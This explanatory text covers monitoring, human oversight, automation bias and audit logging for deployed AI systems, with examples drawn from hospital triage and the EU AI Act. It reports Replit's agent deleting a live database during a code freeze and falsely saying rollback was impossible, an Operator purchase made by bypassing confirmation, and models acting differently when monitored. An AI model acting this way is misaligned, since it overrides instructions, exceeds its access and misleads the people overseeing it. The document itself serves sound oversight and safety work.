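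CUSUM and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method both need labels. For the triage model, CUSUM is probably more practical because the hospital knows the normal error rate fairly well and wants to detect a particular increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method is better when a false alarm would cause serious problems or people need to defend the result to an outsider, since it makes few assumptions about how errors arise.

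### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

The methods above raise alerts about a system as a whole. Other monitors check every decision and flag the ones that look wrong, which causes a different problem when faults are rare. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of faulty decisions and 2% of good ones.

| Per 100,000 decisions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
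| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, or about 4%, are real. At 500 decisions a day, the staff would get about ten alerts a day, and a real one roughly every other day. They could easily stop taking the alerts seriously.

Catching more faults would barely increase the share of alerts that are real, which would stay below 5% even if the monitor flagged every faulty decision. To make half of the alerts real, the provider would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%.

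A second check on each flagged decision, with the same accuracy as the first, would raise the share of alerts that are real to about 67%. It would also discard nine real faults along with most of the false alarms. The calculation assumes the two checks make independent errors, which is doubtful for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave.

A high share of false alerts may still be acceptable if checking them takes little effort and the faults are serious. A nurse can retake a patient's temperature in a minute, so 22 false alerts for each real one might be worth it to find a missed case of sepsis.

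### How feedback can mislead

Labels can also be wrong or unrepresentative in ways that better statistics can't fix. One cause is that acting on a correct warning may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose the triage model marks 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the 60 cases. Only 15 patients then deteriorate, so 85 of the warnings look false in the records when only 40 were.

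When doctors prevent the harm that the model warned about, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If the provider retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that the warning signs are harmless. The hospital can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each warning and by judging warnings against evidence that treatment doesn't change, such as blood samples taken on arrival.

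Monitoring can also make the model look better than it is. Doctors order more tests for patients in the urgent levels, so they find more infections there. A patient with the same infection in a less urgent level may go home untested and never appear in the records as an error. The model then seems to catch almost every case. Testing a random sample of patients from all levels in the same way would give a fairer estimate.

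User complaints are a biased sample as well. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote an expert's warning that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. According to research they cite, some people don't report problems because it takes too much effort or because they don't know they can. A patient who waits too long may not know an AI system was involved. Ratings can also be biased towards approval, as with the users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

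Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 200 of its 10,000 users. One in ten of these users complains, and one in 200 of the others complains for unrelated reasons, so the provider gets 69 complaints. If the number of users who get bad answers doubles, the provider gets 88 complaints, an increase of only 28%, which it could mistake for ordinary week-to-week variation.

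### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Most of the tests described so far used artificial changes in stored data. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three real infrastructure faults in a live service. They intermittently worsened the answers of Claude, the company's language model, in August and early September that year.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main correction |
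|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Corrected routing on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler | Late August | A fault in choosing the next word sometimes discarded the most likely one | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

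The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

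Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups first. It reports that its evaluations did not capture the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows how hard it would have been to detect the early routing fault from an average failure rate. Suppose a normal server fails on 10% of test questions and a wrong one on 30%. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate rises to 10.16%, and testers would need about 140,000 questions to distinguish the rise from chance. If it affects 16%, the rate rises to 13.2%, and about 400 questions would be enough. Testers could have found the difference much sooner by comparing the types of server, even while few requests were affected.

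Users noticed the problems first and began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, when reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

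Diagnosis was slow for other reasons. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which protects users but hid many of the faulty answers. The compiler fault was also inconsistent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

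Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and tests for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. It still asks users for reports, which helped it isolate the faults.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows the final step of the loop. On 12 September, the company reported that it had introduced fixes for every fault and would keep monitoring them. It closed the incident on 17 September, although the postmortem describes one routing fix as still in progress on Amazon's platform.

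The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first correction, even though users had complained from the start. The postmortem details the causes but gives no figures for how much worse the answers became or how many people complained, so nobody outside the company can calculate how early a CUSUM chart of complaints would have raised an alert.

### The NIST report and its six categories

The routing fault was an infrastructure failure, but users experienced it as a less capable model. Providers often assign infrastructure and model capability to different teams, and Rao and colleagues also separate them in their March 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and it divides the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories.

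| Category | Question | A difficulty that the report identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift, often without good labels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little is known about who uses it and how they respond |
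| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Benefits are hard to measure, and harm may be spread thinly over many people |

Rao and colleagues mainly document problems and do not recommend particular tests or thresholds. Participants wanted to know how to set a baseline and how large a departure from it should trigger action. They also described a lack of trusted standards, the cost of monitoring, and the conflict with privacy that Anthropic encountered. Some warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data are easy to get. For example, a hospital might track only the triage model's inputs because they are available immediately.

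The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is. The workshop quotations come from notes rather than recordings. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts the six categories for audits and proposes treating an audit as a statistical problem of detecting violated constraints under uncertainty, much as Podkopaev and Ramdas do for error rates. This requires agreeing on the constraint first. The paper's example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rates differed by race, and the developer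 replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Both sides used the same data, and more monitoring would not have settled which definition of fairness to apply. The provider has to make that choice before release to complete a trustworthiness profile.

### Post-market monitoring under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a system for monitoring them in use, in proportion to the technology and its risks. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act.

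Under the Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, one purpose of post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original text required the European Commission to adopt a template for these plans by 2 February 2026.

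The deployer holds much of the evidence. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, or that the provider may collect from other sources. The maker of the triage model can't calculate how many patients with sepsis the model ranked too low unless the hospital shares their diagnoses. The two organisations would have to agree on which data to share, how quickly, and who examines the data.

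The general duty also sets no error rate, sampling frequency or maximum time to detection. One provider could find a doubling of errors after three days and another after 33, and both could have a documented system. Regulators would have to judge whether the slower system was proportionate to the risk. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

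## Stepping in when something goes wrong

A monitor that finds a fault after three days instead of 33 helps patients only if somebody acts on the alert. An intervention is an action that changes or stops what a running system does. It requires someone with the authority to act, enough information to choose the right action, a working control, and enough time.

Suppose a night nurse sees that the triage model has given level four to a confused patient with grey skin. She needs to see which readings the model used and have permission to change the level without waiting for a doctor. The system then has to accept her correction and move the patient up the queue before they deteriorate.

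### The time condition

An intervention can prevent a harm only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(act) < T(harm)

where every time runs from the moment of the fault. Suppose an AI agent that takes five actions a second starts deleting the wrong files. A person needs 12 seconds to notice, five to decide what to do and three to stop it. In those 20 seconds, the agent completes 100 actions.

A stop button that worked in one second instead of three would prevent only ten of those actions, while a program that detected the deletions within one second would prevent 55. If the company can tolerate at most ten wrong actions, it has to slow the agent to one action every two seconds or let a program stop it without waiting for a person.

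The condition must also hold when the person is slow to respond. If the person is away from the screen one time in ten and takes five minutes to respond on those occasions, the agent completes 1,500 actions in that time.

Designers can also postpone the harm. If the system moves deleted files to a holding area for an hour, the person who responds after 20 seconds can restore all 100. An approval step goes further by blocking an action until somebody approves it, but the work then moves only as fast as the reviewer. At five actions a second, an agent that asks about one action in 100 produces a request every 20 seconds. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each request has no spare time, so a backlog will build up. To keep the reviewer busy only half the time, the agent could ask about at most one action in 200.

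The thermometer monitor doesn't meet the time condition for the first patients affected. It waits for two days of low readings and then allows four hours for a response, but sepsis can kill within hours. The monitor protects later patients, but the first ones depend on a nurse noticing that they look ill and overruling the model.

### What the system has to allow

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, gives engineers a framework for controllability, the property that allows intervention. A controllable system must present its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A dashboard with no controls is therefore not enough, and neither is an off switch on a system that nobody can observe.

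TS 8200 also covers handovers, in which one controller releases a set of control points, such as switches or software functions, and another takes them over. If the nurse in charge goes off duty before her replacement has logged in, the triage model has no controller in the meantime. ISO/IEC recommends designing handovers to reduce uncertainty on both sides, and estimating the time and other resources they require.

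The specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or execute feasible instructions. It lists interrupted communication and security problems among the causes. A stop command sent over the same connection as all other communication will fail when that connection fails.

ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the control. This separation matters because typing "stop" into an agent's chat window relies on the model to interpret the message and comply, while revoking the agent's database password doesn't depend on the model.

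ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 with guidance on human control and monitoring. It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025.

### Article 14 and the European draft standard

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

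The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, a 2022 paper on public services, criticised the draft law for paying little attention to overseers' own responsibilities. The Act now makes deployers responsible for part of this. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use of the system if risks or malfunctions arise. Under these rules,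 a hospital that made a junior night nurse responsible for oversight without authority to overrule the model would be at fault, even if the system had a good stop button.

Article 14 sets no maximum time for an intervention. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3, that covers timing and other details. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Danish Standards reports that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly so that companies would have such standards first.

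The draft's table of contents, available free from DIN, starts with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", then divides oversight measures into three categories. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Example for the triage model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Each morning, a senior nurse checks a sample of the previous day's levels | It mostly helps later patients |
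| Alert-triggered intervention | A program alerts a nurse if a patient with very low blood pressure gets level four | Nobody acts if the alert fails to appear |
| Continuous monitoring | A coordinator watches the queue throughout the shift | Attention fades when little goes wrong |

A hospital would probably need all three. Alerts are the fastest way to catch anticipated faults, while a retrospective review can find unexpected ones. Alerts are less useful when faults are rare, because few of them are real.

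The draft has a separate clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which would apply to a card-payment system that approves purchases in a fraction of a second. The provider could set a spending limit that the system can't exceed, and let staff refund wrong payments later. VDE likewise advises providers to build in constraints that the system can't override.

Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency is stricter. AESIA (2025) usually recommends "human-in-the-loop" oversight for high-risk systems, in which a person approves each action beforehand. It discourages "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person reviews actions afterwards, because some effects on people's rights are hard to reverse. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor approves or adjusts each dose before the patient takes it. This is workable for a few planned doses a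 day, but a pump that adjusts the flow every few minutes could not wait for a doctor, and the delay could harm the patient.

Other headings in the draft cover overload, conflicts and limits on the risk that may remain when deployers carry out the measures. The last suggests that a provider could not leave every danger to the hospital's nurses, but the heading alone doesn't show what the limit is.

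### Disregard, override, reverse and safe state

The draft lists four intervention functions, which closely match the wording of Article 14.

Disregarding an output means not acting on it, as when the nurse sees level four, judges it wrong and calls the doctor anyway. This works only while the output is advice. If the software has already moved the patient to the back of the queue, ignoring the number on the screen doesn't move the patient forward again. Disregarding the output also fails if the system treats silence as agreement, for example by sending a patient home automatically unless somebody objects within ten minutes.

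An override replaces the output with a person's decision, as when the nurse changes level four to level two. That decision can be wrong, and the override can also fail unnoticed if the model recalculates the level after the next pulse reading and puts the patient back at four. The system therefore needs a rule that a person's decision stands until a person changes it.

Reversal undoes an effect that has already occurred. The hospital can restore a patient's place in the queue, but not the two hours she spent waiting. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot take back an email that someone has read. When an effect cannot be reversed, the most anyone can do is compensate for it, for instance with an apology or a refund.

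Reversing an action also takes preparation, because somebody has to save the earlier state first. The software company Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days before deleting it permanently, so a customer has a week to ask for it back. Wrong data can also spread. If other programs have copied a wrong allergy record, restoring the original doesn't correct the copies.

A safe-state transition moves the whole system into a condition where it does no harm. For the triage model, this could mean switching it off and having nurses rank patients by the paper-style score. TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". Few systems have a state that meets this standard in every situation. A driverless car can stop safely in a car park, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is very dangerous. An insulin pump that shuts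 down stops giving wrong doses, but the patient's blood sugar will rise until they get insulin another way.

Stopping halfway through a task can also cause damage. If an agent has taken money out of one account and not yet added it to another, an immediate halt leaves the books wrong. TS 8200 includes the term "atomic operation" for an operation that a system is guaranteed to perform completely or not at all. An agent that works in such steps can stop between them without leaving one half finished, but the stop has to wait until the current step ends.

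### Do people catch the errors?

All four functions depend on somebody recognising the error. In experiments, doctors often failed to do so when a confident suggestion was on the screen.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to standard risk categories. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each X-ray. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

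| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right category only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A similar rate among triage nurses would reverse the earlier comparison of two triage systems. System B passes 270 of its wrong levels to a nurse. If she saw B's level first and corrected only 45.5% of them, about 147 would remain. Together with the 30 errors that B never flags, that would leave 177 patients with a wrong level, compared with 100 under System A. Reading X-rays is a different task from triage, so nurses could do better or worse.

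Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because only half of the cases had errors planted in the advice, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients.

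Having an AI system explain its output may not help people spot its bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians, who judged the likely causes of patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray behind the prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could have been due to chance. The explanations sometimes highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

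These explanations were images, and clearer ones might work better. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and also found no significant benefit from explanations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely between tasks, so a nurse may still improve on a triage model's results, but a provider can't assume that she will.

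Workload makes errors harder to catch. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people detected failures of an automated engine monitor well when watching it was their only task. When they had two other tasks as well, far fewer than an emergency nurse usually has, they missed many failures, especially if the automation had worked consistently until then. A reliable system can therefore get worse oversight than an erratic one, because people have less reason to keep checking it.

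As a partial remedy, the nurse can record her own triage level before she sees the model's. The suggestion then can't influence her judgement, and the software can send any disagreement to a colleague. But this takes as long as triage without the model, so a hospital might do it only for a sample of patients or for those at highest risk.

Independence also matters where the law requires two reviewers. Article 14 prohibits acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. It allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches, a quarter would get past two independent reviewers. If the same high confidence score misleads both, nearly half could get past them. The European draft includes a clause on "manual reviewer independence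 mechanisms" for these systems.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. Even so, he found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

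Suppose an agency buys a model that wrongly flags many families for investigation, and answers critics by saying that a caseworker reviews every flag. If she approves nearly all of them, her review does little to protect the families. When a case goes wrong, she may take the blame for a decision she had little realistic chance of correcting, while the agency and the company that built the model avoid blame.

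Supporters of oversight can answer that poor results in some experiments don't make it useless everywhere, and that removing the caseworker would leave the families with no one to notice even the most obvious errors. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer, but it doesn't justify counting her as a safeguard without evidence that she catches errors, which is the practice Green criticizes.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Under this proposal, the public could then review that justification.

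Article 14 only partly meets this demand. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could read as requiring evidence. But on automation bias, it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed wrong advice, so awareness is a weak safeguard. The European draft goes further, at least in its headings, with separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 also states that the effectiveness of control can be tested.

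AESIA describes one such test, a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records whether staff notice. For the insulin pump, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to identify and correct it. AESIA wants this mode to run only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

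If a nurse catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. People also look harder when they know they are being tested or when errors are common, so the test may overstate her usual rate. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for tools in images resembling luggage scans missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. To plant 50 errors at a realistic rate of 2%, the hospital would need 2,500 test cases, which would take about 14 hours at 20 seconds each.

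A test is also of little use unless somebody has decided beforehand what to do if staff fail it. The hospital could set a minimum share of planted errors that nurses must catch, and switch the model off, redesign the screen or add staff if they catch fewer. Without such a rule, a poor result could lead only to another training course.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live company database despite instructions to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds programs from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

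Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data used by the live application and called this "unacceptable". The cause is less certain. When questioned, the agent generated the explanation that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty, but such generated text is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

Lemkin had the authority to order a freeze but no working means to enforce one. SaaStr described a true freeze as "simply impossible" on the service at the time, since the instruction was only text that the model might not follow. The agent also had direct access to the production database, because development and live use shared a single database. SaaStr admits it had not realised this. The service had no mode that let users discuss plans with the agent while preventing it from making changes.

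The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Until then, he had been relying on the system that caused the damage to tell him whether it could be reversed. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack called the affair a social media storm and suggested that Lemkin had perhaps failed to read the manual. Reading it would have helped with the recovery but not with the freeze.

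The remaining problem was time, because a single command can delete a database almost instantly. No one watching the screen could have stopped it. Only a restriction set beforehand or a way to reverse the deletion afterwards could have solved this.

According to SaaStr, Masad announced changes within 72 hours, including automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but did not think they amounted to a true freeze.

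Replit's current documentation describes stronger safeguards. The agent can't modify the production database and reads production data from a read-only copy. When a customer publishes a new version, the service flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer test them on a copy and applies them only after approval. Another Replit guide describes checkpoints that can restore the database along with the files.

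Removing the agent's write access is the most important of these changes, because it works even if the model ignores instructions and nobody is watching. The approval step is weaker, because a customer who approves the warnings without reading them could still lose records. When the customer publishes, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live database, and renaming a column without confirming the new name can discard the column's data.

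Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a similar case a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the Replit deletion and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made by bypassing a required user confirmation step. A payment service could have enforced confirmation without relying on the agent, by refusing any purchase without a code from the user's phone.

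## Records that let others check what was done

After the Replit deletion, Jason Lemkin questioned the agent that had caused it and got a wrong answer about whether he could recover the data. Investigators need better evidence, which usually comes from an event log, an automatic record of what a system did and what people did to it.

An intervention is auditable if an outsider can later establish what the system did, what the overseer saw, who acted, on what authority, when, and with what effect. The draft international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines auditability as the ability to collect the evidence an audit needs and make it available. A hospital that stores every triage decision but can't find a particular patient's entries meets only the first half of this definition.

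### A record of one override

In this invented record, a night nurse sees a confused patient with grey skin and changes the triage model's level four to level two.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Visit 40617, override 213 | Which decision was this? |
| System | Triage model, version 4.2 | What was running? |
| Inputs | Age 71, pulse 104, temperature 37.8, blood pressure missing | What information did the model use? |
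| Output | Level 4 at 02:14:07 | What did the system do? |
| Display | Level 4, pulse and temperature, no warning about missing data | What did the nurse see? |
| Person | Staff number 2207, logged in with her own card | Who acted? |
| Authority | Triage nurse, may change any level without approval | On what authority? |
| Action | Level changed from 4 to 2 at 02:16:31 | What did she do, and when? |
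| Reason | "Confused, grey, possible sepsis" | Why did she do it? |
| Effect | Moved from 14th to 2nd in the queue at 02:16:32, seen by a doctor at 02:25 | Did it work? |

The record needs separate fields for the model's output and what the screen displayed, because the nurse may not see everything the model used. Here the model had no blood pressure reading, and the screen did not show that it was missing. If the record held only the output, an auditor would know that the nurse disagreed with the model but not that the screen had omitted this important fact.

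The record also needs separate fields for the action and its effect, because the model may undo an override when it recalculates the level. The effect should come from the queue software, which holds the patient's actual position, since the button registers only that the nurse pressed it.

An auditor also needs some information from outside the record, such as the hospital's list of permissions from that night. If the hospital overwrites the list whenever somebody changes jobs, nobody can tell a year later whether the nurse had the authority to act. Similarly, nobody can tell how version 4.2 of the model worked if the provider keeps no copy or description of it.

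The hospital should also record the cases in which nurses leave the level unchanged. Without the total number of cases, nobody can tell whether the nurses approve nearly everything, because twenty overrides in a night is a high rate for 50 patients but a low one for 500.

A log with this much detail contains sensitive health data. ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard on audit trails for electronic health records, limits the audit record to identifiers and links to parts of the patient's file. This keeps clinical details out of the log, but if somebody later corrects the temperature in the file, an ordinary link would lead to the corrected reading. The auditor needs the reading that the model used, so the link has to point to a saved version of the file from that time.

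### Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), these logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes that require a new assessment), support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system in operation.

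None of these three purposes is to explain a decision to a patient's family, and a log could probably serve all of them without showing what the nurse saw. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems. According to VDE, their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

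Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the triage model runs on the hospital's own servers, the provider may have no such logs, but Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers such as the hospital.

Six months may be too short for some investigations. A family might learn only from an inquest ten months later that an AI system had ranked their relative. A hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the entry by then.

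### The European draft standard on logging

The draft standard prEN 18229-1, from May 2026, would turn Article 12 into more detailed requirements for providers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have circulated it for comment.

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. Its examples include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. An expected change that does not happen also counts as an event. If the triage model normally returns a level within two seconds and one night returns nothing, the log should show this. A crashed model can't log its own failure to respond, so a separate program has to time its responses.

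prEN 18229-1 explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system was functioning for an authority or the provider to check two things. One is that the system matched the version placed on the market, and the other is that it stayed within its intended purpose. The sample record goes further. A log could show that version 4.2 was ranking adult patients, as intended, and leave an auditor unable to find out who changed a level or why.

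The provider has to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and its hazardous situations (circumstances in which something could harm people). Under the draft, the provider first checks whether any of the possible harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until people can identify and attribute the harm. For a patient with missed sepsis, that might take weeks. For a system that reads breast X-rays, it could take years, because a missed tumour may be found only at a later screening, and the six months in Article 19 would then be far too short.

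The draft groups the events to log by what people will use them for. The examples here are invented.

| Use | Event that the triage system might log |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | A patient's level rises from four to one within an hour |
| Noticing possible substantial modifications | The hospital starts entering children, although the provider assessed the model only for adults |
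| Post-market monitoring | A nurse changes a level, or a confirmed diagnosis arrives |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system | The share of patients without a blood pressure reading passes 5% |

A separate part of the draft covers remote biometric identification.

Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to log. ISO/IEC explains in its draft that developers can't fully know what is important to record until the system is running, and that this can change over time. After the faulty thermometers, for instance, the hospital would probably add each thermometer's batch number to the record. This would help with the next fault but would not identify the patients affected by the last one. This is a reason to record slightly more than the known risks require, although doing so conflicts with the wish to collect as little personal data as possible.

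The European draft also has clauses on storage, retention, protection and privacy. According to VDE's summary of the corresponding part of the international draft, an organisation's rules determine who can read, write or delete logs, and third parties get access only if they have permission and can store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. Legally required logs need lasting storage and backups, but the organisation does not have to keep everything indefinitely.

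### How the European draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970

The European draft's requirements include content from the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which supplies most of the technical detail. A log entry, for example, can include a time, a source, a type of event (such as an override), the data itself and a severity. Entries can come from normal operation, automated monitoring or human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970 also requires providers to explain how they decide which events matter, how accurate their timestamps are, and what the system does when the log's memory is full.

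*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division of labour as deliberate. Under a 1991 agreement, the international and European standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work. The European standard connects the international one to the AI Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

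Neither standard was finished in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. ISO (2026) does not list it among the standards published in July, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page for the German version, still refers to the final draft. These listings do not show whether ISO has published it since.

### Why a system should not write its own log

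The international draft allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system. An outside component usually provides better evidence, because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. An agent that can write to its own log may also overwrite it by accident, much as Replit's agent deleted the database. And when a system crashes, a log that it writes itself tends to stop when investigators need it most.

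A company can put a separate program between an agent and its tools. The program passes on each command and records it with the tool's reply in a log the agent cannot edit. The hospital could similarly benefit from having both the triage model and the queue software record each level. If the model records level two and the queue software records level four, comparing the logs reveals an error between the two systems that neither log would reveal alone.

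Even a separate logger records only what passes through it, so it misses anything an agent does to the database by another route. It also can't show why the agent chose a command. The logger can fail without anyone noticing, so the international draft includes a clause on monitoring the logging component.

### What a hash chain proves

Even a separate logger doesn't stop an administrator from editing the log later. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, often 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and a good function makes it infeasible to find two texts with the same code. For each new event, the logger calculates a code from the event and the previous code:

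h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

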